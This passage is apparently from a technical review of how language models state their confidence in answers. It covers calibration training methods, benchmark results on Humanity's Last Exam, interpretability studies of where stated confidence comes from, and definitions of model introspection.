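CALIBER gave better calibration and discrimination than RLCR for the 7B model, but the two methods were nearly equal for the 30B model. The researchers chose the best of several saved versions of each model by its ECE and AUROC on the same 1,000 problems used for these results, so the figures probably make every method look somewhat better than it is.

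On new tasks, CALIBER's advantage over RLCR for the 7B model was mostly in calibration. On trivia questions, for example, CALIBER had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.161 and 0.814 for RLCR. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training reduced the 7B model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.584 to 0.585. The 30B model improved on both measures on GPQA, with ECE falling from 0.248 to 0.025 and AUROC rising from 0.626 to 0.731.

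Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets for the two numbers to test whether it matters which target is used for which number. On mathematics, the 7B model trained with swapped targets did about as well as CALIBER. On all three new datasets, ECE was higher with swapped targets for both model sizes.

Another result in the study suggests that much of the discrimination comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. One comparison method rewards the model for stating, after its answer, a confidence that matches the group's success rate, which is the same for right and wrong answers to a question. This method had the highest AUROC on trivia for both model sizes, 0.840 and 0.868, even though its training never rewarded the model for telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

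### Numbers a model rarely writes

In a September 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues describe an obstacle to all training of this kind. They use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence values that a model writes before reinforcement learning. In three models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

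A model can't learn much from numbers it hardly ever writes. If π_i is the probability of writing value i and u_i is its expected reward, training pushes the model towards that value with a strength of

π_i × (u_i − average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.30 with probability 0.01. The push towards 0.30 is then about 0.004. If the model wrote both values equally often, the push would be 0.106, 25 times as strong. The same formula applies to ConfTuner's loss, which uses the exact average over all values instead of a sampled estimate. ConfTuner's large gains on some models show that a weak push slows learning but doesn't always prevent it.

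When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. In their benchmark results, however, AUROC averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.719 for the original model and 0.824 after RLCR. Confidence still responded too little to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

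The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The original model writes 50 answers to each question. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30. The researchers use the same number of examples for every target value so that the model also practises writing low numbers. The model learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers.

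These targets average out to the correct probability for each question, but they would make a model underconfident if it were very good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it could do this perfectly, it should state a confidence of 1 for each right answer, not 0.80. Reinforcement learning with a Brier term can correct this later.

Used alone, CalibSFT improved calibration on new tasks but worsened discrimination. Starting reinforcement learning from a model trained with CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods the researchers tried, on mathematics and on new tasks. With one of these methods, C3RL, the gain on new tasks was almost entirely in calibration. ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.174, but AUROC rose only from 0.622 to 0.630.

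### How much carried over

The next table compares each model before and after this training. The figures for new tasks are averages over datasets.

| Method and model | Training data | ECE, same kind | AUROC, same kind | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
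| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.16 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.71 |

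In every row, calibration and discrimination both improved somewhat on both kinds of task. The test sets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. On new tasks, ECE after training was still between 0.13 and 0.25, far too large for a user to take the models' stated confidence at face value. All of these models are also small compared with current frontier systems.

Some of the improvement on the training task comes from higher accuracy rather than better confidence reports. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose by more than 20 percentage points during RLCR, and the RLVR results showed that such a rise can lower ECE by itself.

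### Lower error from better answers

A model that always states 0.95 confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.70 when it is right 25% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Each percentage-point gain in accuracy then lowers the ECE by 0.01, as long as confidence stays the same.

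Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, give a real example. They tested OpenAI's reasoning models on Humanity's Last Exam and on the much easier GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages, and the error is the root-mean-square calibration error:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
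| o1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0 | 93 | 83 |
| o1 | GSM8K | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |
| o3 | Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3 | 55 | 34 |
| o3 | GSM8K | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |

o1 seems excellently calibrated on GSM8K, with an error of 4, but it was almost as confident on the hard test, where it was nearly always wrong. The newer o3 had a much lower error on the hard test, mainly because it stated lower confidence. It was also less confident on GSM8K, which made its error there six times as high as o1's.

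Han and colleagues compared these errors with the errors from random confidence scores attached to the same answers. On the hard test, random scores gave an error of 36, not significantly different from o3's own 34. The researchers also saw no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy across bins. The lower error therefore doesn't show that o3 had learned to recognize its mistakes. The model's confidence on GSM8K also depended on the prompt. Asking o3 to explain its confidence score reduced its error there from 24 to 9, although it didn't give the explanation.

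### Current models on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects and reported that leading models had low accuracy and poor calibration on it. Scale AI, which helped build the test, publishes accuracy and calibration error for newer models. In late November 2026, the top two entries on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test had accuracies of 54.8% and 46.5%. The table's other rows are May 2026 figures from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the calibration error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 95% confidence.

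| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error with a constant 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 40 |
| Second highest, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 51 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 71 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |

An error of 39 is much lower than the errors above 80 that were normal when the test came out, but the most accurate model scored almost the same as it would have by reporting 95% confidence every time. The model may have varied its confidence, but its error gives no evidence that its reports were better than a constant 95%. Differences in accuracy also account for most of the gap between GLM 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

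Accuracy can't explain the second entry's lower calibration error, since it was right about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but had an error of 20 instead of 51. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so this model's average confidence can't have been much above 67%. (Scale's calculation seems to differ slightly from the standard one, since o1's error of 83 is less than its gap of 85.) The model was clearly less overconfident, but a model can achieve this by stating lower numbers everywhere, as o3 did. The leaderboard doesn't include AUROC, which would help to show whether this model did the same or became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

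The test's creators accepted short-answer questions only if several leading models got them wrong, which also made early models look worse. Even a perfectly calibrated model fails 30% of the questions on which it states 70% confidence, and a test made up of those failures would show an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 0%. Newer models weren't used in the selection and are less affected by it, so their calibration errors could be lower for that reason alone.

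Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because they cause confident right answers to be marked wrong. A 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, described in an earlier version of the article *Humanity's Last Exam*, suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organizers partly replicated the finding and have since released revised versions of the test. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 80.2% of questions correctly on one of these, the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond. A model with that accuracy that always stated 95% confidence would have a calibration error of only about 15 percentage points.

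## What inside the model produces the number it states?

In the models whose internals researchers have studied, stated confidence depends partly on a signal that forms right after the answer, before the request for a number appears. This signal contains information that the answer's token probabilities lack, which suggests that the model evaluates an answer separately from choosing it. But the extra information predicts whether the model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

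### When, and from what?

A model could work out its confidence from the question and answer only when prompted for it, or it could do so as soon as the answer is complete and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call the first account just-in-time computation and the second cached retrieval.

The accounts also differ over what the number is based on. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer. For a language model, that signal is the token probabilities, so a model that gave "Suez" a high probability would also state high confidence in it. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the finished answer, so a model can have low confidence in the answer it chose. A person can similarly recall a name and then, on hearing it aloud, recognize that it is wrong.

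When a model computes its confidence is independent of the information it uses. It could store a copy of its token probabilities before it is asked for a number, or evaluate its answer separately only when asked.

### Looking for a stored signal

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given earlier, a line break, a list of ten confidence phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". The model's choice of phrase had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

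At every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one token depend on earlier tokens, but not later ones. The request for confidence comes after the line break, so any confidence signal in the activations at the line break must have formed without the request.

To test whether the model computes its confidence before the final colon, the researchers used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations. Their pattern was the difference between the average activations at the line break for 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the pattern couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the pattern at the line break raised the confidence the model went on to state, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. If the model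 computed its confidence only at the final colon, steering at the line break should have had no effect. The effect there was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break did nothing.

Patching tests whether the natural signal is enough to produce the report, which steering does not show because it makes an artificial change. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and stated confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The line break alone therefore carries some, but far from all, of the signal behind the report.

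To test whether the reports get worse without the signal, the researchers ablated it by replacing the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the reports, but the same change at the next token had no effect.

The line break might still hold only a summary of the answer's content, from which the model computes its confidence at later tokens. To test this, the researchers replaced the line-break activations of a confident answer with those from a doubtful answer to another question. Stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. They also swapped activations between answers of similar confidence to control for general disruption. This test might not distinguish a confidence signal from a summary, because a summary of a doubtful answer could also lower stated confidence. The steering result suggests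 more than a summary, because the steering pattern was averaged over many questions, which removes most of the content of any particular answer, and it still changed the stated confidence.

Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how the signal reaches the stated number. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the first word of about 10% of reports, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of reports, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of reports, in the earlier layers 22 to 28. The signal seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the stated number.

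Stored confidence isn't the only route to the reported number. With the full list of phrases, blocking all later tokens from reading the answer changed 70% of reports. When only the line break could still read the answer, 40% changed. So some tokens in the instructions must normally read the answer directly, and since the instructions contain the request, part of the evaluation may happen after the model reads the request. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism in the cases they studied.

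The experiments also measured what happens when the model reads its answer rather than when it writes it. The researchers argue that the two are equivalent because the activations depend only on the text so far. But that text differed, because the original prompt began with the instructions about confidence and the later one began by announcing an answer that the model had given before. The same signal could plausibly form during ordinary writing, but the experiments don't test this directly.

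Most of the results held for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping worked at the line break but ablation did not. Information about confidence was also present throughout the later part of the reasoning, so the line break was probably not essential.

### More than token probabilities

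To compare the two accounts of where stated confidence comes from, the researchers tried to predict it from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. When the researchers added the activations at the line break, those explained another 38%.

The 10% is low partly because the reports themselves vary with the prompt. Even the model's own earlier ratings of the same answers, made when it first gave them, explained only 40% of the variance in the later ones. Still, if the model were simply reading out token probabilities, they should explain much more than 10%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the activations determine the answer's first word, also left stated confidence unchanged.

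So the first-order account fails for this model, at least in its simple form. But average token confidence still predicted correctness slightly better than verbalized confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71, so this failure doesn't show that the second signal predicts correctness better. The additional variance could reflect the quality of the answer, but it could also reflect the topic, the style of the question or a tendency of the model.

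A second study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the signal helps the model find its own errors. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B its answers to about 7,200 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer. The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It rejected few answers, but about 84% of those it rejected were wrong. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

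According to the researchers, a purely first-order system could never reject its own answer, because the answer it chose is by definition the one its signal supports most strongly. This argument works best for a choice between two options, where the chosen answer always has a probability of at least one half. On an open question, the chosen answer may have a probability of only 0.3, which would be a good reason to reject it.

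Among the wrong answers, verbalized confidence predicted which ones the model would accept as correct with an AUROC of 0.74, while token confidence did no better than chance (0.48). But the two signals separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 for verbalized confidence and 0.76 for token confidence.

When the model changed a wrong answer, a probe that read the activations at the line break predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 whether the new answer would be right. The model's observable confidence signals combined reached only 0.48. The internal state therefore seems to contain a little information about correctness that the reports don't contain.

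### Standing by an answer

If verbalized confidence estimates correctness, it should predict whether a model later gives or withholds an answer mainly because the model withholds answers that are probably wrong. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, giving eight combinations of model and question set. In a separate step, it rated its confidence in each answer, using either one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. Later, given a new prompt containing its answer, the model chose whether to give that answer to a user or abstain.

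For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculated two AUROCs on the same answers, the usual one for correctness and one for how well the signal separates answers the model stood by from those it withheld. The gap is the second minus the first:

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, phrases | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Verbalized confidence, numbers | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
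| Token confidence, after temperature scaling | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

The row for numbers excludes one combination in which Gemma 4 stated 100 almost every time. Verbalized confidence was a weak predictor of the truth and a better predictor of what the model would do next. Token confidence predicted both about equally well.

The standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, the models generally abstained less, but the pattern was the same. The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four question sets of varying difficulty. The gap for verbalized confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

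### Is the gap only a threshold effect?

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that confidence tracks something other than correctness. Suppose a model states the recalibrated values of signal B, 0.90 and 0.30, and withholds every answer at 0.30. Its confidence predicts whether it withholds an answer with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. The gap is 0.19, as large as those in the table, even though the confidence is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness. Any graded signal that determines a yes-or-no decision can produce such a gap.

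Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalized confidence that token confidence could predict. For each combination of model and question set, he fitted a straight line predicting verbalized confidence from token confidence and kept only the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted values. He used token confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer because it was the best available guide to correctness. If the residual were only noise in the report, it should predict neither correctness nor the later decision.

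When Kumaran removed token confidence from the phrase ratings, the residual predicted the decision in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). When he instead removed verbalized confidence from token confidence, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). He concludes that verbalized confidence contains a component related to commitment but not to correctness.

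The test does rule out noise that affects only the report. The stated confidence and the later decision must share something besides the evidence in the token probabilities. But a mistaken estimate of correctness could be that shared component. Suppose token confidence gives each answer's true chance of being right, either 0.7 or 0.3. The model also makes a separate estimate, which is 0.2 too high or too low at random. It states this estimate and withholds every answer below 0.6:

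| True chance of being right | Error in the estimate | Stated confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.9 | Stand by it |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | Withhold |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.5 | Withhold |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Withhold |

With the same number of answers in each row, the residual equals the error. Its AUROC is 0.5 for correctness and 0.83 for the decision, the same pattern Kumaran found. Yet this model has no separate readiness to commit, only a flawed estimate of correctness that it uses twice.

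The prompts may also explain part of the result. The confidence request and the decision request both included the model's previous answer and required a judgment on it, while token confidence came from the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang showed that surrounding text can change how a confidence signal ranks answers, so the two judgments may agree only because their prompts were similar.

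### Does confidence drive the decision?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used steering to try to show that a model's confidence causes it to abstain, rather than only predicting that it will. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. In GPT-4o, token confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did. Adding verbalized confidence improved the prediction further in all four models tested, even though it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

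The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B, which normally abstained on 28% of the questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

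The study's design makes these impressive numbers hard to interpret. The researchers built the steering pattern from answers with a large or small margin between the probability of the best option and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern contains the inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. The 67% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The model abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, so shifting probability away from that option is almost the same as deciding not to abstain.

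Kumaran's later study of commitment includes a cleaner test in Gemma 4. He derived the steering pattern from confidence ratings that the model gave before any mention of abstaining, then removed the part it shared with a similar pattern for token confidence. Steering towards low confidence still raised the abstention rate. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model abstained on only 15% of questions to begin with. So something specific to verbalized confidence can influence the decision to abstain. The experiment doesn't show that the written number itself does so, and Kumaran instead attributes both the number and the decision to a common internal state.

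The earlier abstention study also provides some evidence against the claim that confidence forms only after the answer. Just before Gemma 3 chose an option, its activations already explained 39% of the variance in the confidence it would later state. In the trivia experiments, where the model had no options to choose from, the comparable figure was about 20%. The figure is probably higher for multiple-choice questions because the prompt contains the answer, so the model can begin to evaluate it before choosing.

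### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model's activations may contain information about correctness that its stated confidence does not reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested for this in three open model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model each question many times to measure how often it was right. They then trained two probes on the model's activations, one to predict this success rate and the other to predict the model's stated confidence.

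Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success-rate probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the stated-confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine similarity of their directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to report its confidence accurately, but doesn't use it in its reports.

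Many probe directions in a large space can predict the same quantity, so two directions at right angles could still belong to related signals. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them almost as far apart as random sets. Another method, which compares average activations for high and low values, gave a similarity of up to 0.26. The two signals are thus largely, but perhaps not completely, separate.

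With this second method, the similarity became strongly negative, as low as −0.63, when a single prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is doubtful. The prompt asked for the rating first, and they say they used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning that could contaminate the rating, so the change must come from the wording of the task.

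Their steering results show that the confidence direction controls the number. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence rose from 23% to 99% as they varied the strength of steering. They then chose the strength separately for each question so that the stated number would match the success rate predicted by the first probe. This lowered Mistral's ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. The improvement shows that the probe's predictions are good and that steering can make the model state them, but not that the model can use the same information without steering.

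These models rated their chance of solving a problem without producing an answer, so the results aren't direct evidence about a signal stored after an answer. But Kumaran found a similar separation after the answer. In Gemma 4, a probe at the token after the answer predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with only 0.66. The two directions had a similarity of −0.01. The results for Gemma 3 were nearly the same.

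The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is partly unavoidable. The model's computation determines its decision, so its activations can in principle predict the decision perfectly. Whether its answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model. If a model has learned a false date for a treaty, its activations may contain nothing that marks the date as false.

### From the signal to the number

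The model still has to turn a stored signal into a word or a number, and this last step may add its own bias. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied this step in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took wrong answers that the model had stated with high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases in which this made the model much less confident. They then traced which parts of the network accounted for this drop in confidence at the point where the model writes its number.

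A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced most of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. Largely the same components mattered on all three question sets, which suggests a general tendency to write high numbers rather than a separate mistake about each subject.

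When the researchers replaced the output of Llama's top ten components with an average, its ECE on one set of factual questions fell from 0.570 to 0.018. However, a nearly constant number, like signal A's, could produce an equally low ECE. The selected cases were also unusual in that the model was more confident in a wrong answer than in the right one, so the components could partly reflect a preference for the model's own answers.

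Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with stored confidence. The signal at the line break could determine which answers get higher numbers, which would mainly affect discrimination. Later components could then raise all the numbers, which would mainly affect calibration. No one has yet tested whether both happen in a single model.

### Self-evaluation or readiness to commit?

The first of these studies concludes that verbalized confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation", and the later one that it reflects readiness to commit. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns where the number comes from and the second what it predicts. If the number came from a separate, second-order evaluation that made consistent mistakes, it would still predict the model's decisions better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran, the lead author of both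 studies, likewise presents the commitment finding as compatible with a second-order account.

The later results do count against calling the evaluation "sophisticated", if that means it adds knowledge about the answer's quality. In the models that answered without reasoning, the part of verbalized confidence that token confidence couldn't explain did not predict correctness. The evidence for reasoning models is less clear. Verbalized confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token confidence in 4 of 7 comparisons, but token confidence is a poor measure after long reasoning.

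I think the evidence best supports a modest version of both readings. The models evaluate their answers using more than token probabilities, and the result affects both the number they state and whether they stand by the answer. It is still unclear whether that result is a poor estimate of correctness or a disposition to commit to the answer. One way to find out would be to change the penalty for a mistake and ask for confidence again. An estimate of correctness should stay the same, while a disposition to commit should weaken as the penalty rises.

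Training with a Brier term improved the discrimination of verbalized confidence in several small models, so a model can learn to base its report on better information. None of the experiments described here compared a model's internals before and after such training to see whether it changes the stored signal or only how the model reads it out.

All of the internal experiments needed access to the models' activations, so they used open models. These had 3 to 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of late 2026. The behavioural tests of commitment included larger models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, but none of the current frontier models. Four of the six studies come from the same group at Google DeepMind and rely heavily on Google's Gemma models, so the stored signal in particular needs confirmation by other researchers in other models.

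## Can a model be well calibrated without any access to its own states?

Yes, a model can be perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence simply matches its success rate on each topic. That confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Anyone with enough of the model's graded answers can calculate these rates without looking inside the model. To show that a model's confidence comes from its own states, researchers have to compare the model with an outsider who has the same visible information. In most comparisons so far, the outsider has done about as well as the model.

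### A table with two lines

In signal B, 45 of the 50 answers in the upper group are right, and 15 of the 50 in the lower group. Suppose the upper group contains all the geography questions on the test and the lower group all the chemistry questions. Someone who has seen the grades could write this table:

| Topic | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Geography | 0.90 |
| Chemistry | 0.30 |

As a confidence signal, the table is identical to the recalibrated signal B, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.8125.

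Within each topic, though, the table assigns every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. On a test with only chemistry questions, it would not help a user choose which answers to trust.

A language model could have learned the same table. If it writes "90%" after a geography answer, it may be applying a rule about geography questions. Its calibration and discrimination scores would then look the same as if it had checked its own memory.

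The table is perfectly calibrated without access to any internal state, but a model can also have such access and be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model has an internal state that tracks each answer's true chance of being right, which is either 0.90 or 0.30. The model reads this state correctly but reports 0.99 when the chance is 0.90 and 0.80 when it is 0.30. These reports are signal B in its original form, which has an ECE of 0.295.

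Access doesn't guarantee discrimination either. Suppose a model truthfully reports the probability it gave to each answer, 0.9 for half of them and 0.6 for the rest, but has learned so many false facts that only 60% of the answers in each half are right. The reports describe the model's state perfectly but have an AUROC of 0.5. This can happen because calibration and discrimination depend on how the reports relate to whether the answers are right, whereas introspection requires the reports to match the model's state.

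### What would count as access?

Philosophers use "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice directly but others have to infer from behaviour. For language models, its definition compares the model with an observer who knows only the input and output text.

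*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition about computation. It defines introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. A model could therefore have privileged access even if an outsider could get the same information with a probe that uses more computation. The definition is harder to apply to an outsider who needs a lot of training on graded answers but very little computation for each new question.

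The stricter definition of introspection was a response to a weaker one by Comșa and Shanahan (2025). Their paper, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. They asked Google's Gemini whether its sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was high or low. Gemini could sometimes infer the answer from the style of its own text, and they accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

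Song and colleagues object with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the reading. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection.

They also repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. After a request for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and after a request for a factual one they reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models given the same prompt and sentence.

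Comșa and Shanahan accept the weaker notion because some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people observe their own minds directly. On this view, people work out their own states much as they work out other people's, so a definition that demands direct access might exclude human introspection. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish also use a liberal definition, to cover animals and AI. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states and can use that information to control its behaviour.

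The weaker notion is enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to trust, and even the topic table may be enough. Privileged access matters if the model's reports are supposed to reveal something an outside evaluator would miss.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, takes a position in between. Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact about its state internally before putting it into words, but Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

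*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals. The other is second-order computation, meaning the report must come from a representation of another representation, such as "guessing produced this answer".

Some researchers consider privileged access alone insufficient for self-monitoring, because everything a language model does uses its hidden states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its internal representation of the review, but it doesn't thereby represent anything about that representation. Similarly, a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would often be correct without any self-monitoring.

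This condition is stricter than the second-order account of stored confidence that Kumaran and colleagues support. That account requires only a separate evaluation of the finished answer, which a model could make by reconsidering the question as an outsider would, without representing any of its own states.

| Definition | Can the model infer its state from its own output? | Must it beat an outsider? | Must it represent its state as such? |
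|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | No | No |
| Song and colleagues | Only if outsiders can't do so as cheaply | Yes | No |
| Lindsey | No | No | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

### How much the question gives away

Some real prediction methods resemble the topic table. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studies methods that use a model's internal state, before it answers, to predict whether the answer will be wrong. The paper argues that these methods often rely on information in the question instead of anything specific to the model.

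One shortcut is the topic. On a set of factual questions called ParaRel, LLaMA-3-8B got most questions right in some domains and most wrong in others, so a predictor could do well by recognizing the domain. Another is the format, since a guess is right half the time on a two-way question but almost never on an open one. Faulty answer keys create a third. If a key accepts only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who worked in several fields, a predictor can learn which kinds of questions have incomplete keys.

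Seo and colleagues estimate the contribution of the model's own state by subtraction:

contribution of the model's state ≈ performance with all information − performance with question information only

For the topic table, both terms on the right are 0.8125, so the contribution is 0. But the subtraction can underestimate the role of the model's state. A model that checked its memory would find more geography there than chemistry, so its findings would partly overlap with the topic, and the subtraction attributes all of that overlap to the question.

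Simple text baselines have matched probes of hidden states in other studies. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt did at least as well as an early-layer probe in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions. Probes of the best layers did better than the classifier, however, and both methods predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether they were right.

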